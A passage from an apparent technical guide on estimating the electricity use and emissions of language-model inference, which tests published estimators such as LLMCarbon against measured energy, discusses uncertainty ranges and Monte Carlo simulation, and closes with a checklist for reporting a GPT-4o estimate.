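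To test a FLOPs-based estimate, the auditor would also need the number of active parameters in each phase, the precision and the type of chip. To estimate emissions, they would need the servers' location and the site's PUE. The auditor could then publish the ratio of estimated to measured energy and keep the rest confidential.

Developers of closed models can have them evaluated in a secured testing sandbox for the AI Energy Score benchmark, according to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*. A sandbox test would measure how much energy a model needs for a standard task on known hardware. It would not capture the batch sizes, idle machines and cached context of the real service, which can change the energy per reply more than the choice of model does.

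## Checking an estimate against measured energy

Outsiders can't meter a closed model, but researchers have metered open ones, and companies have published the footprints of a few training runs. The developers of two estimators described earlier have compared their estimates with such data. Faiz and colleagues report that LLMCarbon came within 8.2 per cent of five published training footprints. Vartziotis and colleagues report errors of 5 to 27 per cent for their July 2026 estimator. Whether either tool would do as well on a new case depends on how the comparisons were made.

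A fair test requires fixing the estimator's inputs before seeing the measured energy, because a utilisation figure from the measured run already reveals most of the answer. It also requires measurements that weren't used to fit the estimator's constants, since fitted constants will match those readings fairly well whether or not the formula is right. The estimate and the measurement need the same system boundary. Otherwise, leaving the host server out of the estimate could hide an overestimate of GPU energy. The test needs enough cases, of different sizes and designs, that a few lucky matches can't decide the result.

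### LLMCarbon's five training runs

The five runs are Google's T5, GShard and Switch Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's XLM. Faiz and colleagues took both the "actual" emissions and LLMCarbon's inputs from two earlier papers, one by Patterson and colleagues and one from Meta. The inputs included the speed each chip achieved, its average power including its share of the server's power, the PUE and the carbon intensity. LLMCarbon itself calculated only the operation count, 6ND.

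The predicted and actual emissions are therefore the same product with one factor changed, and everything else cancels:

predicted emissions ÷ actual emissions = 6ND ÷ reported FLOPs

The published inputs are enough to check this. In the table, a zettaFLOP is 10^21 operations, and N is the dense base model for GShard and the Switch Transformer.

| Run | N × D, in billions | 6ND, zettaFLOPs | Reported zettaFLOPs | Gap | Published error |
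|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 × 500 | 33.0 | 40.5 | −18.5% | −2.2% |
| GPT-3 | 175 × 300 | 315 | 314 | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| GShard | 2.3 × 1,000 | 13.8 | 13.3 | +3.8% | +3.8% |
| Switch Transformer | 7.41 × 2,000 | 88.9 | 82.2 | +8.2% | +8.2% |
| XLM | 0.55 × 7,000 | 23.1 | 23.9 | −3.3% | −3.5% |

The published error for GPT-3, like those for GShard and the Switch Transformer, comes entirely from the difference between the estimated and reported operation counts. The small difference for XLM comes from rounding its actual emissions to 39 tonnes. The 8.2 per cent error therefore shows how well 6ND matches a reported FLOP count, and the comparison does not test the rest of the tool.

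OpenAI's reported count for GPT-3 was itself calculated as 6ND, so the GPT-3 row does not test the FLOP formula. Its 0.3 per cent error comes only from rounding the parameter count.

The T5 row in Faiz and colleagues' table is inconsistent with their prediction. With the 500 billion tokens listed, the formula gives 33.0 zettaFLOPs and about 38 tonnes, against the published 46.7. That error is more than twice the stated maximum. Their prediction of 45.66 tonnes requires 600 billion tokens, which reproduces the 2.2 per cent error exactly. Either the table has a misprint or the calculation used a different input.

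The comparison didn't test LLMCarbon's formula for estimating chip speed, the input that outsiders find hardest to supply, because Faiz and colleagues entered the measured 19.7 per cent of peak. With the formula's fitted constants at neutral values (one for the multiplier, zero for the added term), GPT-3's 10,000 chips would reach 7 per cent of their peak speed, and the predicted emissions would be about 1,550 tonnes instead of 554. The real constants may bring the result much closer to the truth, but the comparison can't show how close.

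The five comparisons also bypassed the power step by using measured average power. The original paper's energy calculation multiplies each component's peak power by the training time and the efficiency. *End-To-End Carbon Footprint Assessment and Modeling of Deep Learning*, a 2024 review of the tool by Faiz, Jiang and Chen, leaves out the efficiency. Only the version with measured power has a published check, and nobody can use it before a run. The review repeats the 8.2 per cent figure. It also acknowledges that the tool's estimates of speed and training time ignore efficiency while the chips load the model's weights, and that the tool's efficiency data come from power-hungry GPUs.

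### A baseline that doesn't add up

Faiz and colleagues also compare LLMCarbon with mlco2, the older web calculator, and report that mlco2 overestimated the five footprints by 69 to 132 per cent. This makes LLMCarbon look far better, but the mlco2 figures are hard to reproduce. For GPT-3, the calculator's method gives:

10,000 chips × 14.8 days × 24 hours × 0.3 kilowatts × 0.429 kilograms ≈ 457 tonnes

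That is 17 per cent below the published 552 tonnes, and including the PUE of 1.1 raises it only to 503. Faiz and colleagues list 955. For XLM, the same calculation gives 31 tonnes against an actual 39, while they list 67. They attribute the overestimates to the assumption that every chip runs at its peak speed and peak power. But a calculator that starts from hours doesn't use the chip's speed, and the V100's rated 300 watts is lower than the measured power in both runs, because the measurement includes the rest of the server. Patterson and colleagues' own test of mlco2, described earlier, showed no general tendency to overestimate.

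### One latency for inference

The evidence for LLMCarbon's inference estimates is the single GPT-3 batch described earlier, which took 3 seconds, compared with a predicted 3.1. Faiz and colleagues assumed the same PUE and carbon intensity for the measured and predicted runs and concluded that the emissions agreed to within 3.3 per cent.

That percentage is the estimated latency of 3.1 seconds divided by the reported 3 seconds. Nobody measured the energy, so the comparison doesn't test the chips' power draw, which the published equations get wrong. If "3 seconds" is rounded to the nearest second, the latency estimate could be anywhere from 11 per cent too low to 24 per cent too high. Even if the energy had been measured, one batch size on one type of chip would be weak evidence, because batch size strongly affects energy.

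### The July 2026 estimator's four comparisons

Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) measured the GPU energy of many open models in *From Prompts to Power*. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted their estimator's memory factors to that study, then compared it with measurements they attribute to the same study. The estimates and measurements both assume 500 input and 500 output tokens. The last column gives the measured energy divided by an operation count of 2 FLOPs per parameter for each of the 1,000 tokens.

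| Parameters | Estimate | Measured | Error | Measured energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0118 Wh | 0.0093 Wh | +27% | 2.1 pJ |
| 24 billion | 0.0324 Wh | 0.0263 Wh | +23% | 2.0 pJ |
| 70 billion | 0.1707 Wh | 0.1792 Wh | −5% | 4.6 pJ |
| 72 billion | 0.1707 Wh | 0.2333 Wh | −27% | 5.8 pJ |

The estimator and the measurements both cover only the GPUs, so their boundaries match. But the measurements come from the same source as the data used to fit the estimator's factors. Those factors contain six adjustable numbers, and the comparison has only four points. The errors of up to 27 per cent therefore show how well the estimator fits data from its own source, and errors on an unfamiliar model or server would probably be larger.

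The value in the 72-billion row matches the 70-billion one to six decimal places, so Vartziotis and colleagues appear to have reused the number. The measured energies of the two models differ by 30 per cent, so a single estimate can't match both. Vartziotis and colleagues acknowledge that models of similar size can differ in architecture. They also suggest that measurements include system-level overheads, but that can't explain these errors, because Caravaca and colleagues left the processors, memory and disks out of their measurements.

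The totals don't follow from the published formula either. With the printed constants, the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model is about 0.36 watt-hours for KV-cache reads and 0.43 for the whole request, two and a half times the 0.17 in the table. The estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model is 0.019 watt-hours, about twice the measured value. Someone who implements the estimator from the paper would therefore get much larger errors than the paper reports.

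The measurements are also in question. Caravaca and colleagues' published list of models gives 0.0835 watt-hours per prompt for Llama 3 70B and 0.0870 for Qwen 2.5 72B, less than half the values in the comparison. The list doesn't give prompt and reply lengths, so a shorter workload could explain the lower figures, but not why the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models are only 12 to 19 per cent lower in the list than in the comparison. Measured against the list, the estimates would be 40 to 104 per cent too high.

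### What Caravaca and colleagues measured

The study is a much better resource than the comparison drawn from it. Caravaca and colleagues made more than 32,500 measurements, covering almost a million prompts, on 21 GPU configurations. They started with 55 open models, from 125 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, then changed one feature at a time, such as the number of layers or the width, for a total of 155 architectures. The chips ranged from the small T4 to the H100, and the largest set-up had 32 A100s.

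Caravaca and colleagues ran all the models on vLLM, a program for serving language models, on rented Google Cloud machines. They sampled GPU power during each run and divided the energy by the number of prompts in the batch. Most prompts and replies had fewer than 1,000 tokens. Renting virtual machines let them try many chips cheaply but gave them no access to power readings for the host's processors, memory and disks. They cite an earlier finding that these account for about 12 per cent of energy. Google measured the host's share at 25 per cent, so a total derived from this study needs a larger allowance for the host to match a commercial service.

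A straight-line fit to parameter count alone explained only about half of the variation in energy between models (R² = 0.49). Some models of equal size differed nearly tenfold in energy use. On the same L4 chip and with the same prompts, OPT-2.7B used more than twice as much energy as Gemma 2B, although they are almost the same size. A version of Gemma 7B narrowed to 1.1 billion parameters used almost as much energy as a 2.8-billion-parameter version, even though it needed less than half as many operations.

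Caravaca and colleagues then trained several statistical models to predict energy from a language model's design, the hardware, the batch size and the prompt and reply lengths. They kept all measurements of Qwen 2.5 14B out of the training data to use as a test. The best predictor, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), had a mean error of 10.5 per cent, while a linear model was off by 158 per cent. On 125 further runs that mixed short and long prompts, the mean error was 13.6 per cent.

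This is close to a fair test, because the data were new and the boundary matched. But only one model was held out, and the predictor was trained on five other sizes of that model, Qwen 2.5. The predictor also requires the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The team's browser extension applies the method to ChatGPT and Gemini by guessing each model's size from benchmarks and comparable open models, which brings back the problems described in the previous section.

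### Measured energy per FLOP

The four measured values in the comparison above imply effective energies of 2.0 to 5.8 picojoules per FLOP, a threefold range on GPUs alone. No single constant fits them. The best compromise, about 3.4 pJ, would be 1.7 times too high for the 24-billion-parameter model and 1.7 times too low for the 72-billion one. Because of the doubts about the two larger values, it helps to look at the study's other results too. Dividing the energy per prompt by its FLOPs gives:

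| Model and chips | Conditions | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 A100s | One prompt at a time | 160 pJ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 A100s | 100 prompts together | 4.5 pJ |
| OPT-30B, one A100 | 900 input tokens, 100 output | 4.8 pJ |
| OPT-30B, one A100 | 100 input tokens, 900 output | 18 pJ |
| Llama 2 13B, one A100 | Dense model | 5.8 pJ |
| Mixtral 8x7B, two A100s | Mixture of experts | 11 pJ |

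The last two rows assume 300 input and 300 output tokens. The published list doesn't include the workload for these models, but its figure for a single prompt to Llama 3.1 405B matches one in the text for those lengths.

Batching has the largest effect. The 405-billion-parameter model took 29.4 seconds to process 100 prompts together, compared with 15.4 seconds for one, and used less than three times as much energy in total. The energy per prompt therefore fell 36-fold, while the FLOPs per prompt didn't change. In the running example, where each picojoule per FLOP adds 0.028 watt-hours, the GPUs alone would use 4.5 watt-hours without batching and 0.13 with it.

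The OPT-30B rows have the same operation count under the 2N rule because both requests have 1,000 tokens. Across all the models that Caravaca and colleagues ran on an A100, adding 800 input tokens to a short request multiplied its energy use by 2.19 on average, and adding 800 output tokens multiplied it by 11. The rule predicts a factor of five in both cases. Each extra output token therefore used roughly eight times as much energy as an extra input token.

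That ratio allows a rough check on the running example, in which nearly all the tokens are output. If the ratio also holds on H100s, output tokens account for almost nine tenths of the energy in the 500-in, 500-out comparison. The four measured values then become 3.5 to 10.4 pJ per output FLOP, or 0.10 to 0.29 watt-hours for the example's reply. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the GPUs' share is 0.14 watt-hours, towards the bottom of that range.

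The range comes from dense models, but the example assumes a mixture of experts. Mixtral has about the same number of active parameters as Llama 2 13B and used 1.9 times as much energy per prompt. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in a closer comparison. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about a billion active parameters, used up to 54 per cent more energy than the dense OLMo 1B. The paper traced the difference to the expert layers' GPU code, which ran 20 per cent slower than ordinary matrix multiplication at a batch size of one and 63 per cent slower at eight. Routing tokens to experts added very little time. An estimate that uses only active parameters is therefore likely to be too low for this kind of model, even when the parameter count is right.

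Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues handle the spread by giving memory operations a separate energy constant. They fit constants of 1.86 pJ per FLOP and 4.317 pJ per memory operation to measurements of 13 dense models on H100s. The FLOP constant is 3.6 times the 0.52 pJ that the July 2026 estimator takes from microbenchmarks, probably because it also absorbs power that the chip draws outside its arithmetic units. Their four-parameter SIMPLE law has a mean error 3.1 to 3.5 times smaller than that of earlier formulas. It accounts for attention heads sharing keys and values, which the July 2026 estimator leaves out.

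### The case against equations

*LLMCO2* (2024) directly challenges equation-based estimates of inference, arguing that a FLOP count can't capture the difference between prefill and decode or the features of particular chips. It instead predicts energy with a graph neural network, which takes the structure of the computation as its input. The test used requests from public Azure records of chat and code-completion traffic, run on one to four GPUs, with metered GPU energy averaged over five runs. The mean error was 124.9 per cent for the equation-based LLMCarbon and 15.5 per cent for the neural network.

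This result, based on real energy readings, is far worse for LLMCarbon than its own 3.3 per cent. It doesn't establish how accurate LLMCarbon would be on a commercial service, though, because the batches contained fewer than two requests. The comparison also favours the neural network, which was trained on measurements of the same kind, while LLMCarbon was not adjusted to them.

An estimate that is too low can't miss by more than 100 per cent, so LLMCarbon must have been far too high in at least some cases. Its efficiency formula is a likely reason. When a job uses a few GPUs and the ideal number is in the hundreds, the formula gives a very low efficiency and therefore a very long running time. If the implementation multiplies that time by full power, the estimated energy becomes enormous.

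Fernandez and colleagues found the opposite bias. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, estimates from FLOPs or theoretical GPU utilisation were well below the measured energy. With large batches of requests all available at the start, a well-configured vLLM server used up to 73 per cent less energy than an unoptimised set-up and came within 26.6 per cent of the theoretical ideal. An idealised estimate can therefore be fairly accurate for a well-run batch job but several times too low for an ordinary research script running the same model.

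The two findings are compatible because an equation's error depends mostly on the assumed utilisation. Assuming near-peak speed makes the estimate too low, and assuming the efficiency of a badly oversized or undersized cluster can make it much too high.

More cases with metered energy would help show whether an estimate's errors come from its formulas or its inputs. The ML.ENERGY benchmark could supply some, since it measures models' energy use under realistic serving conditions across different tasks. An estimator's developer could fix the inputs for a set of models, publish the predictions and only then look up the measured results. Neither LLMCarbon's check against five training runs nor the July 2026 comparison was done this way.

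### Whether the right order of magnitude is enough

Vartziotis and colleagues say only that their comparison shows the correct order of magnitude and scaling. They recommend the estimator for choosing between models and for design-stage decisions, and metering for exact accounts. This is reasonable, because a design team has nothing to meter yet, and an error that shifts two estimates by the same proportion, such as a wrong PUE or a wrong chip, cancels out when the team compares them.

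The defence holds for large differences between similar models. The estimated energy use of the 70-billion-parameter model is 14 times that of the 8-billion one, and the measured ratio is 19. Someone deciding whether to use a small model for a simple task would reach the right conclusion from either ratio.

Comparing models by operation count fails when their designs differ in ways that a FLOP count doesn't capture, because the estimates then don't share the same errors. Based on operation counts, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, should need about an eleventh of the energy of Llama 3.1 405B. In measurements by Caravaca and colleagues, it used almost twice as much, 0.69 watt-hours per prompt against 0.35. Hardware explains part of the discrepancy, since DeepSeek-V3 ran on 32 A100s and Llama on 16 H100s, and an A100 at its rated peak needs 1.8 times as much energy per FLOP. The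 remaining discrepancy, about twelvefold, comes from memory traffic, communication between chips and everything else the count omits.

An estimate can also get the direction of a change wrong. Speculative decoding, for example, adds FLOPs even when it saves energy. Fernandez and colleagues measured energy savings of up to 29 per cent at batch sizes of 16 or fewer, but an increase of 26 per cent at a batch size of 128. These results agree with the memory arithmetic described earlier, although the measured break-even batch size was smaller than the calculated one.

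*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tests the kind of choice the defence describes. It compares compressed versions of language models on two programming tasks. FLOPs and measured energy rose together when the models looked for security flaws, but were uncorrelated when they looked for duplicated code. Some models with similar FLOPs used very different amounts of energy, so an engineer who chose by FLOPs alone would have missed some of the most efficient ones. The researchers suggest inference time as a better guide, which requires running the model but not a power meter. Time is also an imperfect guide, as Karfakis and colleagues' comparison of A100 runs of similar length showed.

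An estimator accurate only to within an order of magnitude also can't settle the best-known dispute in this field. De Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3.

The published errors suggest a minimum difference between two models' estimates that is worth acting on. The July 2026 estimator was 27 per cent too high for one model and 27 per cent too low for another, so its ratio between two models' energy use could be wrong by a factor of 1.27 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.7. A smaller difference between two estimates doesn't reliably show which design uses more energy, even on the data that the developers used to fit the estimator.

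## Reporting an estimate with its range

Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI firm Hugging Face, argues in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous estimate of a prompt's energy use has to be a range. The running example's 0.3 watt-hours is the product of several uncertain inputs, so its range comes from the ranges of those inputs.

### How errors combine in a product

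In a product, errors act as ratios. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the combined factor follows from the logarithms of the individual factors f1, f2 and so on:

ln(combined factor) = √((ln f1)² + (ln f2)² + ...)

If the active parameters and the compute utilisation could each be wrong by a factor of 2, the power by 1.3 and the overhead by 1.2, the squared logarithms of these factors are 0.48, 0.48, 0.07 and 0.03, which add up to 1.06. The square root is 1.03, so the combined factor is e^1.03, or 2.8. Dividing and multiplying the running example's 0.295 watt-hours by 2.8 gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.8. Multiplying the four factors together would give 6.2 and a range of 0.05 to 1.8, but the true value would reach those limits only if all four inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction.

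If each input has a 90 per cent chance of lying within its range, the result has roughly a 90 per cent chance of lying within the range given by the combined factor. If the input ranges are only guesses, the combined range is also a guess.

Nearly all of the range comes from the two large factors. Knowing the power and the overhead (PUE) exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 2.8 to 2.7, while knowing the parameter count exactly would reduce it to 2.1. A factor of 2 for the parameter count may be too small, since published guesses for leading closed models run from 50 billion to several hundred billion. With a factor of 3, the range becomes 0.08 to 1.1 watt-hours. All these ranges assume that the reply has exactly 500 tokens.

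### Inputs that move together

The inputs are rarely independent. A busier chip does more operations per second but also draws more power, and because energy per operation is power divided by speed, errors in the two partly cancel. The power curve that Özcan and colleagues assumed for their simulations puts an H100 at 283 watts at 10 per cent utilisation and 197 watts at 5 per cent. On that curve, halving the utilisation raises the energy per FLOP by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 if power stayed constant. The curve isn't fitted to measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

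Batch size links the inputs in the opposite way. A service with few users has small batches, so each read of the weights produces fewer tokens and utilisation falls. More of its servers also sit idle, and the building's fixed power use is spread over fewer replies. All of this raises the energy per reply, so someone who overestimates the load will underestimate that energy in several ways at once.

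The relationship between parameters and utilisation matters most, because these are the two largest uncertainties. If an estimator chooses both to fit the same price, a parameter count that is too high comes with a speed that is too high, and the errors cancel (although the provider's unknown profit margin then needs a factor of its own). But if the true model is larger than assumed, it may also need more chips and leave less memory for each batch, which lowers utilisation and makes the two errors reinforce each other. With the same four factors as before, the extremes are:

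| Errors in parameters and utilisation | Combined factor | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel completely | 1.4 | 0.21 to 0.41 Wh |
| Independent | 2.8 | 0.11 to 0.83 Wh |
| Reinforce each other completely | 4.1 | 0.07 to 1.2 Wh |

A simple formula can't handle many linked inputs, so researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each input from its range, letting linked inputs vary together, and calculates the energy use. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the range for the estimate.

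### Microsoft's simulation

The best-known example is Microsoft's *Energy Use of AI Inference*. Its formula replaces the operation count and the utilisation with the number of tokens per second that a fully loaded server produces:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ throughput

Oviedo and colleagues took the throughput from published benchmarks of open models on servers with eight H100s, or ten for DeepSeek-R1. They then sampled 10,000 combinations of server power, PUE and reply length. Server power centred on 70 per cent of the maximum, with nine tenths of the values between 40 and 90 per cent. Nine tenths of the PUE values were between 1.05 and 1.40. Replies had a median length of 300 tokens, and every prompt had 500 tokens.

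For three models above 200 billion parameters, the 2025 preprint gave a median of 0.34 watt-hours per query, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 0.18 to 0.67. The 2026 version in the journal *Joule* lowered the median to 0.31 and the range to 0.16 to 0.60. The preprint also included a simulation of long queries, such as those to reasoning models, with a median of 5,000 output tokens. These queries had about 15 times as many tokens and used about 13 times as much energy, with a median of 4.32 watt-hours, which the journal version lowered to 3.91. Both long-query figures are probably too low, because the simulation assumes constant throughput for replies beyond 4,000 tokens, while real servers slow down as the context grows.

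Much of the interquartile range reflects the variety of queries, and would remain even if Microsoft knew every input to the estimate exactly. The middle half of the sampled replies had between 129 and 618 tokens, nearly a five-fold spread, and the energy results spread a little less than four-fold. The running example has a fixed length, so its range reflects only uncertainty about the system.

The simulation leaves out a large uncertainty in throughput, because it calculates throughput from a fitted curve instead of sampling it. In the supplement, two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, with the same prompt and reply lengths, give 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second, which differ by a factor of 1.8 even though the model's design is public.

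The main simulation treats power and throughput as independent. When Oviedo and colleagues instead let power rise with throughput, the median estimate increased by 3 per cent for ordinary queries and 20 per cent for long ones. The assumption therefore has little effect on estimates for ordinary queries on busy servers, the only kind of server the study covers.

The per-query figures exclude spare capacity. For a whole service, the study multiplies energy by 1.31, the product of 1.08 for the daily rise and fall in demand, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for backup servers. It estimates that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours per query, more than twice the median of 0.31. Spare capacity explains a factor of 1.3, and the remaining factor of 1.8 arises because a few long replies pull the mean far above the median.

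All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing and has an interest in low figures. They conclude that policymakers should avoid alarmist claims based on narrow benchmarks. They also assume fully loaded servers, which favours a low result. But the models and benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions.

### Probabilistic carbon models

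*Unveiling the Uncertainty in Embodied and Operational Carbon of Large AI Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the full carbon footprint. It proposes a Probabilistic Carbon Accounting Model (PCAM). The researchers built probability distributions for its parameters from published data on processors, memory and storage, then used these to estimate emissions from both manufacture and operation as distributions. They report errors of at most 7.44 per cent for PCAM and at most 108.51 per cent for LLMCarbon.

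The 8.2 per cent error that Faiz and colleagues reported for LLMCarbon doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they gave the tool the measured speed and power of each training run when they checked it.

A small percentage error also doesn't show that PCAM's ranges are right, because it compares only one central value with one known footprint. A model could have accurate central values and still give ranges that are much too narrow. Testing the ranges requires many cases, to see whether a 90 per cent range contains the true value about nine times in ten.

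A range also lets the estimator choose which value to quote. *CarbonClarity* (2025), a probabilistic model of emissions from hardware manufacturing, uses the 95th percentile as its conservative estimate. If 0.1 to 0.8 watt-hours is a 90 per cent range for the running example, the 95th percentile is 0.8, nearly three times the central value. Anyone who calls an estimate conservative should therefore give its percentile.

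### Why a typical figure misleads an institution

Garland and Heneghan (2026) calculate, in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, that a university would miss 70 to 93 per cent of its annual AI electricity use if it estimated it by multiplying a published figure per query by the number of prompts its staff and students type.

Their model, SULLEE, extends the FLOPs method. For each request, it counts 2 FLOPs per active parameter for each generated token and adds up the memory traffic. Whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or the memory traffic, sets the speed. In the model, chips reach 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 43 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth. The model then accounts for server power, PUE and Microsoft's factor of 1.31. Since the designs of closed models are secret, Garland and Heneghan ran every sampled request through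 four designs based on large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

The 43 per cent comes from a fit to six published benchmarks on Nvidia's H200 chip. On 13 other benchmarks, the fitted model's throughput estimates were within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 cases, and were typically off by a factor of about 1.6. This supports the factor of 2 for utilisation used above, but only when the AI model, the chips and the token counts are all known. The test also covered only speed, not energy.

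Across six types of request, the median energy use per request was 0.297 watt-hours and the mean was 0.797. The mean was 0.26 for ordinary chat and 5.5 for deep problem solving. The most energy-intensive tenth of requests used 58 per cent of the total energy. Multiplying the mean by the number of requests gives the right total, but using the median underestimates it because the median doesn't reflect how much energy those requests used. For a hundred requests from this mix, the expected total is 80 watt-hours, while the median gives 30.

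The second part of the shortfall comes from model calls that users never see, such as the steps of an agent. Garland and Heneghan simulated an Australian university with 20,000 students under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Prompts typed per year | Model calls per year | Mean electricity | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed use, 2026 | 17 million | 19 million | 17.3 MWh | 3.1 to 47.1 MWh |
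| Institution-supported use, 2026 | 32 million | 44 million | 53.9 MWh | 9.8 to 144.8 MWh |
| High integration, 2030 | 65 million | 140 million | 287.4 MWh | 41.5 to 830.7 MWh |

Multiplying the number of typed prompts by the median gives 5.1 megawatt-hours in the first scenario, which is too low by a factor of 3.4, and 19 in the last, which is too low by a factor of 15. Using the mean and counting every call gives 89 per cent of the total in the first scenario but only 39 per cent in the last, because agents' calls carry far more context than ordinary requests. If an institution's staff mostly chat, replacing the median with the mean corrects most of the underestimate. An institution that relies on agents has to count their calls and tokens separately.

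The ranges stay wide even over millions of calls because uncertainty about the provider's model affects every request in the same way. In the simulation, each university therefore keeps one model design for the whole year. Differences between individual requests do average out, and their relative effect is a hundred times smaller over a million requests than over a hundred.

The size of the shortfall depends on the assumed mix of tasks, which is based on judgement, not university records. The assumed share of deep problem solving, for example, is between 2 and 10 per cent of typed requests. The 2030 scenario is a stress test that assumes no improvement in efficiency. A 5.3-fold improvement would reduce its total to that of the 2026 institution-supported scenario. The general point is more reliable than the numbers because it depends only on a skewed distribution of requests.

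### Which published figures can be compared

| Source and date | Method | Workload | What the energy covers | Wh per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | Cost ratio, checked against a cost model | A ChatGPT request | Servers at maximum power, in the cross-check | 3 |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Operation count | 500-token GPT-4o reply | Servers and building | 0.3 |
| Jegham and colleagues, 2025 | Response speed | 300-token GPT-4o reply | Servers and building | 0.42 |
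| Altman, June 2025 | Not given | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not given | 0.34 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | Metering | Median Gemini text prompt | Servers, idle machines and building | 0.24 |
| University of Rhode Island group, August 2025 | Response speed | 1,000-token GPT-5 reply | Servers and building | 18 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | Throughput simulation | Median query, replies of about 300 tokens | Busy servers and building | 0.31 |
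| Hausfather, 2026 | Token logs and published energy factors | One typed prompt to a coding agent | Data centre | 150 |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | Not given | 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | Running the model, plus a share of developing it | 0.6 |
| Garland and Heneghan, November 2026 | Operation and memory counts, simulation | Median of six types of request | Servers, network, spare capacity and building | 0.30 |

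Six of the ten figures fall between 0.24 and 0.42, but the agreement is weaker once the workloads match. The estimates by Epoch AI, Jegham and colleagues, and Microsoft are the easiest to compare, because all three cover the servers and the building and specify a reply length. They give about 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 watt-hours when scaled in proportion to 500 output tokens. This spread is within the range calculated above, but the three estimates assume different models and server loads, so it doesn't show which method is the most accurate.

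Google's estimate of 0.24 watt-hours and Garland and Heneghan's 0.30 watt-hours have similar boundaries but different workloads. Google measured prompts to its chat app, while the 0.30 includes coding and long reasoning. For chat alone, the simulated median is 0.14 watt-hours. Nobody outside Google knows how many of its prompts are long, so the right comparison could be with either 0.30 or 0.14. Altman gave neither the workload nor the boundary for his figure, so nobody can adjust it.

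In Epoch AI's guide, Ostrovsky gives a figure of 0.6 watt-hours per reply, twice the institute's 2025 estimate of 0.3, although both assume roughly 10^14 operations per reply. The new figure includes part of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase doesn't mean that chatbots have become less efficient. The guide doesn't give the calculation or the size of the development share, so attributing the whole difference to development would be a guess.

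The share for development is very uncertain. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, shows that emissions per request can change by an order of magnitude depending on what is counted as training and how many requests the model is assumed to serve. The final training run accounted for 50 per cent of the project's emissions for the language model OLMo, 37 per cent for BLOOM and 4 per cent for the speech model Moshi. The number of requests is just as uncertain, since a company can replace a model after weeks or keep it for years.

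GPT-3's training run used 1,287 megawatt-hours. Spread over a billion requests, that adds 1.3 watt-hours to each; over ten billion, it adds 0.13. If the final run used only 37 per cent of the project's energy, as BLOOM's did, the figures would be 3.5 and 0.35. Because these figures vary so widely, an estimate of development energy should appear on its own line so that readers can leave it out.

### What to state alongside an estimate

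Garland and Heneghan list what providers should disclose with an energy figure, including the tokens, the type of average, the hardware, the load and the system boundary. An outsider's estimate should include the same items and the source of every input, because readers can't check it against the provider's records. Bashir and colleagues add that emissions should be reported separately from energy, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a clean grid for an efficient model, and that the author should give the approximate size of anything left out.

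The table is a checklist, filled in for the running example.

| What to state | Running example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Date and model | GPT-4o, with inputs from February 2025 | Chosen |
| Unit of work | One 500-token reply to a short question, with no hidden reasoning or cached text | Chosen |
| Type of figure | Estimate for one specified reply, not a mean or median of real traffic | Chosen |
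| Active parameters | 100 billion out of 400 billion | Assumed, within a factor of 2 |
| Operations | 10^14 FLOPs, at 2 per active parameter per token, without attention or the prompt | Derived |
| Chip and precision | H100, with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s | Specification published, choice of chip assumed |
| Compute utilisation | 10 per cent of the 16-bit peak, including time spent waiting for memory | Inferred from prices of open models, within a factor of 2 |
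| Batch size and load | A busy server, batch size unknown | Assumed |
| Power | 70 per cent of 1,500 watts per GPU | Measured on other GPUs, within a factor of 1.3 |
| Included | GPU, rest of the server and building, with an implied PUE of 1.18 | Specifications and assumed overhead, within a factor of 1.2 |
| Left out | Spare capacity (perhaps 30 per cent more), training, the internet connection and the user's device | Spare capacity from Microsoft's study, rest not estimated |
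| Energy and range | 0.3 Wh, from 0.1 to 0.8 | Calculated with independent errors |
| What the range means | About 90 per cent, if each input's range is also 90 per cent; 0.07 to 1.2 Wh if the errors in parameters and utilisation reinforce each other | Judgement |
| Carbon intensity | 384 g per kWh, US average, location-based | Measured, location assumed |
| Emissions and range | 0.11 g CO2-equivalent, from 0.04 to 0.3, without manufacture (about 0.0035 g) | Calculated |
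| Check against measurements | None for GPT-4o; the GPUs' share of 0.14 Wh lies within the 0.10 to 0.29 Wh inferred from four open models | Measured elsewhere |

The energy estimate has one significant figure because a range of 0.1 to 0.8 watt-hours is too wide to justify more. A writer with room for only two sentences could write: "A 500-token GPT-4o reply uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours of data-centre electricity, and plausibly between 0.1 and 0.8, if the model has about 100 billion active parameters and runs on busy H100 servers. The figure excludes training and spare capacity, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked it against metered use."
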